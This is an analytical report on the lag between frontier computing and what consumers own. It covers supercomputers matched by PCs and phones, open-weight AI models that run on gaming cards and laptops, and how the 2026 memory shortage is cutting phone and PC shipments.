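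Many programs spend more time waiting for memory than calculating. Linpack hardly tests memory performance, as Strohmaier and colleagues acknowledge. On HPCG, the memory-heavy benchmark that the TOP500 also publishes, El Capitan and LineShine each reach only 1% of their Linpack speed. Japan's older Fugaku has a fifth of LineShine's speed on Linpack but 73% of LineShine's speed on HPCG. *Are Supercomputers Going to Reach the Exaflop per Second Barrier Soon?* (Getov, 2020) found that the top machines ran nearly a hundred times faster on Linpack than on HPCG, with no evidence that the gap was closing. Funding may be one reason. *An Analysis of System Balance and Architectural Trends Based on Top500 Supercomputers* (Sim, Khan and Vazhkudai, 2020) observes that computing centers find it easier to make a case for more FLOP/s than for better memory or storage.

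Strohmaier and colleagues compared the leading machines' Linpack speeds with the speeds of programs that won the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for outstanding scientific applications on supercomputers. Between 1993 and 2014, the winning programs ran on average at half the Linpack speed of the leading machine, and both speeds improved at almost the same rate. This is some evidence that Linpack is a reasonable guide to how quickly frontier machines improve. But experts had spent months tuning the winning programs, so Linpack is still a poor guide to how fast an ordinary program will run.

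The Cray-2 had much higher memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can fetch data, than the PC that matched its arithmetic. The former Cray employee in the Hackaday discussion quoted the machine's manual, which gives 64 gigabits per second, or 8 GB per second. The standard memory in a PC with a 1 GHz Athlon delivered about 1 GB per second. In 2000, the Cray could still easily outperform the PC on programs that used each number only once or twice.

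Memory size creates a harder limit. ASCI Red had nearly 600 GB of memory in 1997, and the Radeon HD 7990 had 6 GB. In 1997 a team won the Gordon Bell Prize by simulating 322 million particles on ASCI Red. If a program stores each particle's position, velocity and mass as 64-bit numbers, the particles alone take up 18 GB. The Radeon could do arithmetic as fast as ASCI Red but did not have enough memory to hold the particles. An RTX 5090, with 32 GB, could hold them. But the Earth Simulator had about 10,000 GB, and an RTX 5090 would struggle with that machine's largest jobs, such as simulations of the global atmosphere.

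A consumer device that does the whole job by itself loses less time moving data between chips than a frontier machine does. ASCI Red needed more than 7,000 processors, which lost time sending each other data, whereas the Radeon had two chips on one card. Thousands of consumer devices connected to match a current AI cluster would lose more time than the cluster does, because home internet links are slow.

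A consumer device that matches an older frontier machine can run the frontier jobs that fit in its memory, need no more precision than it offers, and reuse each number many times. It cannot replace the older machine for large climate, fluid or weapons simulations that need hundreds of gigabytes, or for serving hundreds of users at once. A phone slows down as it heats up, so it may match a supercomputer's speed for a minute but cannot sustain it for a week.

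### From the first product to half of all people

The total wait is the hardware lag, until a consumer device matches the frontier machine, plus the adoption lag, until half of households own a device that fast. A Pentium Pro PC could match the Cray-1 in 1995, 19 years after the Cray-1's release in 1976. But only about half of American households had any computer by 2000, and some of those computers were older and slower. Half of households probably had one that matched the Cray-1 by about 2002, which makes the adoption lag about seven years and the total wait about 26.

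Worldwide, phones closed the gap much later.

| Machine | First phone to match it | Half the world owns such a phone | Hardware lag + adoption lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cray-1 (1976) | 2007 | about 2023 | 31 + 16 = 47 years |
| Cray-2 (1985) | 2011 | about 2023 | 26 + 12 = 38 years |

The Cray-2 was about twelve times as fast as the Cray-1, yet half the world got phones that matched each machine at about the same time. By then even cheap smartphones were fast enough, so most people had been waiting for an affordable smartphone rather than a faster one. Longbottom measured about 340 million operations per second on Linpack for one core of a type common in budget phones from 2015. Eight such cores could do about 2.7 billion if they shared the work perfectly, while Dongarra lists the four-processor Cray-2 at 1.2 to 1.4 billion.

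For more recent frontier machines, speed could again be the limit, because ordinary phones are slower than the best ones. If phones double in speed every 24 months, mid-range models like those with the Snapdragon chip in Chen's list will take more than five years to match the iPhone 16 Pro's speed, and people will take further years to replace their old phones.

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries over two centuries. Because records of first use are often missing, they used the shape of each technology's usage curve to estimate when it arrived in a country. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but newer technologies spread faster. The average delay was roughly 15 years for PCs and less than 10 for the internet.

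A technology's arrival in a country means only that some people there have started using it. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Comin and Mestieri separated the date of arrival from how intensively a country eventually uses the technology. They found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in arrival times but falling further behind in use. For example, a country can get its first computers only a few years after the United States and still have far fewer per person decades later.

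Both studies use a model that assumes each technology follows a similar curve everywhere, so their dates are estimates. They also treat all PCs as one technology, whatever their speed. But the ITU's figures for 2026 fit the same pattern. The internet has reached practically every country, yet the share of people who use it is almost three times as high in high-income countries as in low-income ones. In low-income countries, only slightly more than half of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone of any kind, and many of these phones are simple ones, so half the population may well not own a device that matches even the Cray-1.

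## How soon can consumer hardware run what was recently frontier AI?

A good gaming PC can run AI models that score about as high on common tests as the world's best models did 6 to 12 months earlier. By comparison, phones took 26 to 31 years to match the two Crays. AI's lag is shorter because developers keep getting the same performance out of smaller models, and some developers let anyone download them. But test scores overstate what small models can do, and most people's hardware is far less powerful than a top gaming card.

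### Models that fit on one gaming card

In August 2025 Epoch AI compared the best models of any kind with the best open-weight models that fit on one Nvidia gaming card. It capped model size at 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for its successor, the RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. For each test, it fitted a straight line to each group's top scores over time and measured the gap between the two lines in months.

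| Test | What it measures | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects, with ten possible answers each | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of tests, including the two above | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | Which of two anonymous answers people prefer | 12.4 months |

For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index in December 2024. A 30-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba scored 53 in late July 2025, less than eight months later.

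The index includes both exams, so the three shorter lags partly measure the same thing. The longest lag comes from LM Arena, the only one of the four tests in which people judge the answers. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimize small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. On LM Arena, though, the small models were catching up, gaining 125 rating points a year while frontier models gained 80.

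Later scores suggest that the lag has changed little. *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Google's Gemma 4 31B, released that April, matched OpenAI's eight-month-old GPT-5 at its low-effort setting. In August, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (Willison, 2026) noted that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, which has 27 billion parameters, was only one point behind GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 753 billion. GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4, from March, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). Qwen 3.8 27B was therefore about five and a half months behind the frontier, or slightly more.

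### Open-weight models of any size

Open-weight models of any size trail the frontier by a few months less than those that fit on a gaming card. Epoch AI measures this gap with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date when no frontier model was clearly better. The average gap was four months, or six if the open-weight model has to score higher outright rather than come within the margin of error. Epoch AI had earlier found an average gap of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

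Tests of particular skills give somewhat longer gaps. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on narrow cybersecurity tasks and seven months behind on longer exercises. AISI had earlier measured gaps of six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two more results from autumn 2026.

| Test | Date | Gap for open-weight models |
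|---|---|---|
| Capabilities Index | January 2023 – October 2025 | 3 months |
| Capabilities Index | January – May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity, narrow tasks and longer exercises | Mid-2026 | 4 and 7 months |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cybersecurity index | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The gap may have widened during 2026, but the later results come from different tests, so they are weak evidence of a trend. All these gaps are measured against models the public can use. Leading companies sometimes keep their most capable models to themselves, so the distance to the true frontier is larger.

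### Fitting a model into 32 gigabytes

Whether a consumer device can run a model at all usually depends on its memory. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, twice the memory of an RTX 5090. Quantization, which stores parameters in fewer bits, reduces this to 16 GB at 4 bits per parameter. In practice the 4-bit version needs about 17 GB because it also stores scaling factors shared by groups of parameters.

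The card also has to hold a cache of intermediate results for every token, or piece of a word, the model has read or written. The table applies Epoch AI's assumptions to a 32-billion-parameter model.

| Memory needed (GB) | 16 bits, 8,000 tokens | 4 bits, 8,000 tokens | 4 bits, 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 64.0 | 17.3 | 17.3 |
| Cache | 7.1 | 7.1 | 16.1 |
| Other software needs | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
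| Total | 73.2 | 26.5 | 35.5 |
| Fits on a 32 GB card? | no | yes | no |

Models that reason step by step can average 20,000 tokens per answer, so a model that fits in graphics memory for a short question may not fit for a hard one. Users can shrink the cache or move part of the model to the computer's main memory, though this somewhat reduces quality or speed.

The largest open-weight models are far too big for consumer hardware. MiniMax-M4, which a Chinese company announced in December 2026, has 2.74 trillion parameters, according to Local Model Watch's *MiniMax-M4* (2026). At 4 bits per parameter, it would need about 1,480 GB, roughly the combined memory of 47 RTX 5090s.

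Quantization makes models somewhat less accurate. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, estimates that a typical 4-bit model loses one to three points on the Artificial Analysis index. Published scores come from full-precision versions on servers, so they are slightly higher than what people get at home. Laptop models have been improving fast enough to make up this loss in about one or two months.

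Memory also limits speed. To produce each token, a computer has to read every parameter the model uses for it. For a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, that means reading about 40 GB per token. A 2024 MacBook Pro that reads 546 GB per second can therefore produce at most 14 tokens a second, and in practice produces 8 to 12. Newer "mixture-of-experts" models require much less reading because they use only some of their parameters for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters but uses 5.1 billion at a time, so the same laptop produces 40 to 60 tokens a second. All the parameters still have to be in memory, which takes 63 GB, so the technique helps a laptop with a lot of memory more than a fast gaming card with 32 GB.

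### Why is the lag so short?

Unlike the hardware lag, which compares machines doing the same work, the capability lag also reflects developers' progress in getting the same results with less computation. Google's Gemma 3, released in March 2025 with 27 billion parameters, scores 10 on the Artificial Analysis index. Gemma 4 31B, released about a year later and only slightly larger, scores 39. Much of the improvement in such cases comes from better training data and methods, especially training models to reason step by step before they answer.

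Developers also train small models on the outputs of large ones, a method called distillation. The small model learns from worked answers that would be expensive to produce any other way. DeepSeek did this with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B, using outputs from its own much larger R1. In Epoch AI's data, the model's score on GPQA Diamond rose from 47% to 62% with no change in its size. Large models benefit as well. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines, an American company, used data from Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, in the last phase of training.

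Consumers also don't have to train the models they run, which would take far more computation than running them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train gpt-oss-120b. An RTX 4090 running at its peak 16-bit speed would take more than 900 years to do that much computation, but a high-end laptop can run the trained model.

Finally, unlike a faster chip, a new model can reach people without their buying new hardware. Someone who already owns a suitable graphics card can download a 17 GB model in about 23 minutes over a 100-megabit-per-second connection.

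The lag formula for hardware needs one more term to account for this. Let R be the computing that some level of AI performance needs today, C the computing that a consumer device provides today, and a the continuous rate at which the need falls. After L years the need is R × e^(−a × L), and a new device provides C × e^(gC × L). These are equal when

L = ln(R / C) / (a + gC)

Suppose the need is 100 times what a device provides, and devices double in speed every two years.

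| Yearly fall in the computing needed | Wait for a 100-fold gap to close |
|---|---|
| none | 13.3 years |
| 3-fold | 3.2 years |
| 10-fold | 1.7 years |
| 67-fold | 1.0 year |

If the computing needed for a given level of performance falls threefold a year, the wait drops from about 13 years to about 3. That rate of decline is still too slow to explain Epoch AI's results. At that rate, a lag of seven months would mean that frontier models need only 2.3 times the computing power of a gaming card, and they clearly need far more.

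The 67-fold rate comes from a real case, but it measures the reduction in parameters, and therefore in memory, not arithmetic. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, which OpenAI has never confirmed. In June 2024, Google's Gemma 2 27B slightly exceeded the LM Arena rating of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 with one sixty-seventh as many parameters. This is a single case, and LM Arena mostly measures how much people like short answers, so the rate is probably much lower for demanding work.

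Laptops provide a cleaner example because the most expensive MacBook Pro had 128 GB of memory throughout the period from May 2024 to May 2026. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that, over those two years, the best open-weight model that ran on it at a usable speed went from scoring 10 on a set of tests to scoring 47. The article calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months and compares it with Moore's law. That comparison doesn't work, because a model that scores 40 is not twice as intelligent as one that scores 20. The article's narrower claim that nearly all the progress came from the models is convincing.

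### How many questions can a local model answer?

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, tested whether local models could take over some of the work that people now send to data centers. They collected 500,000 real ChatGPT prompts, 500,000 reasoning questions and 38,500 questions from two exam-style tests. They gave these to more than 20 models that use at most 20 billion parameters per token, and measured the power each model drew on different chips.

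When a question had a known answer, the local model had to give that answer. For the ChatGPT prompts, another AI model judged whether the local model's response was at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model. This is a lower bar than matching the best closed models of the time.

| Year | Best single local model | Questions answered successfully |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | 23.2% |
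| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.7% |
| 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | 71.3% |

The paper's higher headline figure, 88.7%, counts a question as answered if any of the 20-odd models got it right, which assumes that a user always picks the right model in advance. On a test with ten options per question, at least one of 20 models guessing independently would be right 88% of the time. The 71.3% is a better guide to what one person with one model can expect. The best local models did much better on chat prompts (88.9%) than on the reasoning questions (64.9%).

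Saad-Falcon and colleagues also divided accuracy by power consumption. This "intelligence per watt" rose 5.3-fold in two years, which they attribute to a 3.1-fold gain from better models and a 1.7-fold gain from better hardware. The 3.1-fold gain is the rise in the success rate from 23.2% to 71.3%. Since no model can answer more than 100% of the questions, better models can improve the measure by at most another 1.4-fold on this test.

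Running a model at home does not by itself save energy. On the same models, Nvidia's B200 data-center chip got 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt as Apple's M4 Max. Answering 64 questions at once raises a server's accuracy per unit of energy a further 11- to 20-fold. In a simulation, dividing questions between small local models and a large cloud model still used 60% to 80% less energy than sending every question to the large model, mainly because a small model is enough for most questions.

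### What laptops and phones can run

An ordinary laptop with 16 GB of memory can hold Google's Gemma 4 12B, which takes about 6.7 GB when its weights are stored at 4 bits each. Towards AI's *TAI #208* recommends it for limited jobs such as extracting information from private documents. Its factual answers are weak, and it completed only 18% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench Hard, which tests command-line work.

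More memory helps a great deal. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B takes about 21 GB and runs well on a MacBook Pro, according to dsebastien's *Kimi K2.6, Qwen, and Gemma 4*. In November 2026 Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini, a 26-billion-parameter model for Macs with 32 GB. It beats Qwen 3.8 27B on coding tests, according to Faisal's *Thinking Machines Ships Inkling 2 Mini* (2026). Macs suit this work because the processor and the graphics circuits share one pool of memory, so a large model can use nearly all of it.

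Phones are further behind. The technology investor Tunguz (2026) wrote that Google's Gemma 4 E4B runs entirely on a phone and matches GPT-4o, which was then 23 months old. Tunguz put the lag for laptops at three to four months. That is too optimistic for most laptops, because it is as short as Epoch AI's gap for open-weight models of any size, and even the models that run on a single graphics card were further behind.

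Many phones in use could not run such a model. A model with 4 billion parameters at 4 bits takes up about 2.2 GB before it processes any text, which exceeds the limit of about 2 GB that Chen found for apps on an iPhone 11 Pro.

### Reasons to expect a longer lag in practice

A small model can do very well on one test and poorly on a similar one. In Epoch AI's data, Tencent's 4-billion-parameter Hunyuan 4B scored 61% on GPQA Diamond in August 2025, a level OpenAI's o1-mini had reached 11 months earlier. On MMLU-Pro it scored 52%, about the level of a Claude model from November 2023, which is a lag of 20 months.

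Osman (2026) predicted in *The Desktop Frontier* that one RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 came out in June, and by August Qwen 3.8 27B was within a point of it on the Artificial Analysis index. Either Osman was much too cautious or GLM-5.2 has advantages that the index did not measure.

Developers cannot easily tune a model to questions they have never seen. Epoch AI notes evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of its index, the first to rely mostly on private data. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists office work, coding, science and general knowledge as the areas covered. In November Inkling 2 Mini scored 20 on the new index, while Meta's inexpensive Muse Ember scored 36. On the old index in August, Qwen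 3.8 27B had tied with GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models. The two indexes' results are for different models, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the view that public tests overstate the ability of small models.

Small models are especially weak on facts because they have fewer parameters to store them in. On Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, which penalizes made-up answers, Qwen3.5 27B scored −42, compared with −10 for the version of GPT-5 that it matched overall. A local model with web search can look up some of the facts it lacks, but it then depends on computers elsewhere.

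The evidence on long tasks is mixed. The gap AISI measured was three months longer on extended cybersecurity exercises than on narrow tasks. But Qwen3.5 27B beat the same version of GPT-5 by 55 to 46 on agent tests, in which a model carries out many steps with software tools. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust than open ones with similar scores, in ways that benchmarks miss.

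DeepSeek R1 supports that argument. It had impressive scores in early 2025, but *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used it for economically valuable work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues think the open models of mid-2026 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that businesses pay for. However, neither of their examples, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, comes in a size that fits on a gaming card.

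Even when a small model gets the right answer, it may take too long. Qwen3.5 27B generated 98 million tokens to complete the Artificial Analysis index. At 4 bits, a model of this size takes up 15 GB, so the fastest MacBook Pro, which reads 614 GB per second from memory, could produce at most 41 tokens a second. At that speed, completing the index one question at a time would take about four weeks. Artificial Analysis found that a laptop with Nvidia's RTX Spark chip took 18.7 minutes to complete a set of agent tasks with Qwen 3.8 27B. That is fine for background work but slow for someone waiting for the result.

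Few people own the hardware in these comparisons. By the rough estimate used earlier, only about 0.2 billion PCs have a graphics card, and most of those cards have much less than 32 GB of memory. Epoch AI's figure of 6 to 12 months therefore covers only the wait until the first consumers can run a model. The adoption lag adds to that wait, probably by years for phones with enough memory.

The short lag also depends on companies continuing to release model weights. Alibaba offers Qwen 3.6 Plus only as a service, although it releases smaller models from the same family. Meta did not release the weights of Muse Spark when it launched the model in April 2026, but in August it released Muse Glimmer, a smaller model that runs on a single computer (Dent, 2026, *Meta's 'open source' Muse Glimmer model can run on a single computer*). Interconnects expects Chinese developers of open-weight models to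 have funding difficulties, possibly before the end of 2026, and expects these to affect their models three to nine months later. If all companies stopped releasing weights, people could keep using the models they had already downloaded, but the lag would grow by about a month every month.

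## Are consumers now losing computing capacity to data centers?

Consumers' share of the world's computing capacity is falling, and they are buying far fewer new devices, but the total capacity of the devices they own is probably still growing. AI companies are buying so much memory that phone and PC makers now pay several times what they paid for it in 2025. The cheapest phones are disappearing as a result. AI services make up for part of the loss, mainly for people who already own a device.

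### How AI servers made memory scarce

Phones and PCs contain two kinds of memory chip. DRAM holds the data the processor is working on, and flash memory, also called NAND, keeps files when the power is off. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, a kind of DRAM that manufacturers stack in layers beside the processor to deliver data faster. One rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips has 13,400 GB of it, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). That is about as much as 2,200 phones with 6 GB each.

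Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all the world's DRAM and can switch much of their production from ordinary memory to high-bandwidth memory. When they do, consumers lose more memory than AI companies gain. Micron told investors in 2024 that a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much silicon as a gigabyte of ordinary PC memory. AI servers also need large amounts of ordinary DRAM and flash. Chipmakers have favored AI companies because they pay better, according to the market research firm Counterpoint Research, cited in Prokerala's *Global smartphone shipments projected to fall 14 pc in 2026* (2026).

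A new memory factory takes years to build, so for now buyers are competing for a nearly fixed supply. AI companies have reserved much of it in advance. IDC, another market research firm, estimates that supply agreements and firm AI orders take up about half of the available DRAM and flash capacity (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). Many of the agreements run for several years.

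The memory shortage began in late 2025. By October 2026, memory cost phone makers about 4.5 times as much as a year earlier, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). Prices had been rising by 50% to 100% per quarter, but the increase slowed to a little over 10% in the third quarter.

Such an increase affects cheap phones most. Suppose the memory in a $150 phone used to cost $20 and the memory in a $1,000 phone $60. At 4.5 times the price, the cheap phone costs $70 more to make, almost half its old price. The expensive phone costs $210 more, about a fifth of its old price. Its maker also has a larger profit margin to absorb the increase, and its buyers can often pay in installments.

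Manufacturers have raised prices, dropped their least profitable models and put less memory in the rest. iTiger's *IDC Forecasts 11.3% Drop in Global PC Shipments for 2026* gives the example of a phone with 12 GB of memory and 256 GB of storage that might now come with 8 GB and 128 GB at the same price. For about a decade, mid-range phones had been getting as much memory as earlier flagship models. Tech Newsday's *IDC warns global PC shipments could further drop in 2026* reports IDC's warning that the shortage could reverse this trend.

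### Fewer devices, especially cheap ones

Manufacturers shipped 255.3 million smartphones in the third quarter of 2026, 22% fewer than a year earlier, according to IDC's preliminary count. This was the largest year-on-year fall IDC has recorded. *Global Smartphone Shipments Hit a New Low with 20% YoY Decline* (Singh, 2026) reports a similar fall of 20% in Counterpoint's count, to the lowest level in 14 years. PC shipments have fallen less so far. *Third-quarter client CPU shipments declined* (Peddie, 2026) reports that shipments of PC processors fell 6.5% in the same quarter.

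IDC's December 2 forecast is much worse for 2027. In the table, only the 2025 figures describe devices that manufacturers have shipped. The 2025 PC total and average phone price are calculated from IDC's percentage changes.

| | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | 1,267 million | 1,090 million | 953 million |
| Smartphones under $200 | 533 million | – | about 180 million |
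| PCs | about 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |
| Average smartphone price | about $455 | $586 | $682 |

Phone shipments would drop below a billion for the first time since 2012, and PC shipments would be the lowest since 2005. Gangwar reports that IDC does not expect memory supply to improve until the second half of 2028.

Some of the fall in 2027 may come from manufacturers shipping phones early. Between August and December, IDC raised its forecast for 2026 by about 35 million phones and cut its forecast for 2027 by 72 million. In October, it noted that some manufacturers were raising production because they expected parts to be scarcer the following year. GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) points out that shipments include phones that shops have not yet sold. But sales to customers are falling too. In China, they were down 22%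 during the Singles' Day promotions this autumn, according to 凤凰网's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026).

IDC forecasts that shipments of phones under $200 will fall by 353 million between 2025 and 2027, while shipments of all phones will fall by 314 million. Shipments of phones costing $200 or more would therefore rise by about 5%. Some of those will be much the same phones at higher prices. IDC expects every major brand to raise prices by 10% to 30%, and a 20% increase would take a $180 phone to $216, moving it out of the under-$200 group.

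Phones that cost less than $100 are disappearing. Manufacturers shipped 173 million of them in 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, shipments were almost 60% lower than a year earlier (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*). For many people, a phone at that price is the only computer they can afford.

The effect on a region depends on how many cheap phones people there buy. In May, IDC (2026) forecast that phone shipments in 2026 would fall 23% in the Middle East and Africa but only 6.3% in North America, where most phones cost more than $800. GeekRadar reports that IDC expects a further 20.1% fall in the Middle East and Africa in 2027. If both forecasts hold, the region will get 38% fewer new phones in 2027 than in 2025.

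### Gaming cards

Shipments of graphics cards, which matter most for running AI at home, have held up better. They reached 12.5 million in the second quarter of 2026, the most since early 2022, according to TechPowerUp's *Graphics Card Shipments Drop 9.9% in Q3 2026 as Buyers Pull Back*. In the third quarter they fell to 11.2 million, down 6.6% from a year earlier. Shipments of graphics boards for data centers rose 29% that quarter, according to Peddie's *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* (2026). Peddie expects graphics card shipments to shrink by about 9% a year until 2028.

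Supply may already be tightening. According to a Chinese distributors' forum, Nvidia will deliver 20% to 30% fewer gaming chips to card makers between November and January, though Nvidia has not confirmed this. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Reportedly Cuts Gaming GPU Supply by Up to 30%*, found one American shop asking more than $6,200 for an RTX 5090, over three times the official price. A single listing is weak evidence of what people pay, but Faisal also reports that in November one manufacturer charged Chinese distributors nearly $500 more than before for a version of this card.

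The shortage also seems to be delaying cards with more memory. Nvidia's RTX 50 Super series was reportedly ready in July, but its 3 GB memory chips cost two to three times as much as the 2 GB chips in existing cards, according to *Nvidia RTX 50 Super GPUs are reportedly ready, but stuck in limbo* (Morales, 2026). With the same number of chips, a card would have 50% more memory and could hold a larger AI model. When Epoch AI measured a lag of 6 to 12 months between frontier models and those that run on a gaming card, the best card cost less than $2,500. If prices rise far above that, fewer people will be able to run such models, even if the lag stays short.

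### Is the stock of consumer computing shrinking?

A fall in shipments reduces the number of devices in use only if people keep discarding old ones at the same rate, and they appear to be discarding them more slowly. IDC observes that many buyers are keeping their current phones longer, and Counterpoint expects more people to delay a purchase or choose a refurbished phone than to buy a more expensive one, according to 凤凰网's *Counterpoint：预计2027年全球智能手机出货再降6%* (2026).

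About 4.8 billion smartphones are in use, if we again use GSMA's count of people who go online with their own device. At 2025's shipment rate, this implies that a phone lasts about 3.8 years. With 953 million new phones a year, phones would have to last 5 years to keep the number in use constant. PCs would have to last 6.2 years instead of 4.7. Many phones and PCs can last that long, though batteries wear out and software support ends.

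Computing capacity also depends on how much faster new devices are than the ones they replace. The table below is based on IDC's forecasts for 2026 and 2027 and on the assumption that the phones in use at the end of 2025 came from four years of sales at 1.2 billion a year. Capacity at the end of 2025 equals 100.

| End of 2027 | No shortage | Shortage, phones still discarded after four years | Shortage, enough old phones kept to hold the number steady |
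|---|---|---|---|
| Phones in use | 4.8 billion | 4.4 billion | 4.8 billion |
| Capacity if new phones get no faster | 100 | 93 | 100 |
| Capacity if new phones get 20% faster each year | 144 | 131 | 138 |

The shortage slows the growth of capacity. Capacity would shrink only under the pessimistic assumptions that owners discard phones as early as before and that new phones improve by less than about 4% a year. The model may understate growth, because it keeps the average new phone improving at the same rate as before, even though most of the phones that are disappearing were slow.

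But memory could stagnate. Suppose the average new phone had 10% more memory each year until 2025 and has 10% less each year after that. By the end of 2027, the total memory in people's phones would be between 3% lower and 4% higher than at the end of 2025. Phones could therefore become faster without being able to hold better AI models.

Keeping old phones longer also reduces the supply of second-hand phones, which the totals don't show. When owners keep their phones for a fifth year, people looking for their first smartphone have fewer used phones to choose from as well as fewer new ones.

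The shortage only slightly reduces consumers' share of total capacity. If all consumer devices followed the phone model with 20% yearly improvement, and data-center capacity grew 2.6-fold in 2026, consumers would have about 41% of the combined 8-bit capacity at the end of the year, compared with 42% without the shortage. If data centers grew 2.6-fold again in 2027, consumers' share would fall to 23% or 24%, compared with 25% without the shortage. Nearly all the decline comes from the growth of data centers and would happen even if phones still cost what they did in 2025.

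### Can AI services make up for weaker devices?

More than a billion people use AI that runs in data centers. The same amount of memory can serve more people there than in their phones, because many users share it. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion parameters and takes up 500 GB at 4 bits per parameter, which is more than any phone can hold. In Epoch AI's idealized model, a rack of 72 GB200 chips can serve about 870 people at once before it reaches its maximum output. If each customer were waiting for an answer 1% of the time, one rack could serve 87,000 customers, with 0.15 GB of memory for each. Real systems are less efficient, and people tend to ask questions at the same times of day, so each customer would need more memory in practice, but even ten times as much would be less than a cheap phone has.

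Moving memory from phones to data centers could therefore increase the amount of AI that people can use. An old phone displays a chatbot's answer about as well as a new phone does, so online services are a good substitute for an upgrade. But they do not help someone who has no phone, and they do not replace a device's own processor for taking photographs, playing most games or working offline.

Services also have limited capacity. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, could produce if all of them ran Kimi K2.6. The estimate divides the work of producing an answer into two stages. The model first processes the whole prompt at once, at a speed that depends mostly on how fast the chips do arithmetic. It then writes one token at a time, at a speed that depends mostly on how fast the chips read memory. Epoch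 AI calculated the time for each stage, allowed for common methods of overlapping them, and adjusted the results with measurements from 111 test runs. The adjustment lowered the estimated output of a GB200 rack by more than a third, to about 400,000 tokens a second.

The total depends heavily on how much text the model has to process before it answers. The chips could produce 20 billion tokens of output a second with prompts of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with prompts of 128,000 tokens, as when an AI agent works on a large program.

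Demand is harder to estimate. Epoch AI considered what would happen if every software engineer who uses AI daily used as much as staff at Meta or some engineers at Apple, and arrived at 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. It estimates that demand is growing about tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold. Demand therefore nearly triples relative to supply each year, which gives these rough waits until it exceeds what the chips can produce:

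| Length of prompt (tokens) | Supply (output tokens per second) | Wait if demand starts at 200 million | Wait if demand starts at 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 4.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 3.2 years | 5 months |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 10 months | none |

These numbers are very uncertain. Developers also need chips for training, and nobody outside the companies knows how large their models are. The tenfold growth comes partly from Google's token counts, which may include many answers from small, cheap models. Better software will let the same chips produce more but also make new uses affordable. Still, the range suggests a shortage will affect long agent tasks well before ordinary chat.

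Chat users could feel the effects anyway, because both kinds of work use the same chips. Apple reportedly lets some engineers use up to $300 of tokens a day, or $6,000 over 20 working days, while a standard ChatGPT subscription costs $20 a month. An AI company short of chips therefore has a reason to serve the engineers first. Anthropic has already lowered customers' usage limits at peak hours and rewarded them for working at other times.

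Epoch AI expects large models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones. These users may not notice much loss, since small models are improving quickly. But the best models, which a modest subscription often includes now, would be harder for them to afford.

### Will the shortage pass?

Earlier memory shortages ended. The price of a standard PC memory chip roughly tripled between mid-2016 and late 2018, then fell by about two thirds by the end of 2019. During the pandemic, graphics cards sold for far more than their official prices. By 2023, memory was so plentiful that Samsung's chip division lost about 15 trillion won that year. Manufacturers had expanded because prices were high, and the new supply arrived just as demand weakened.

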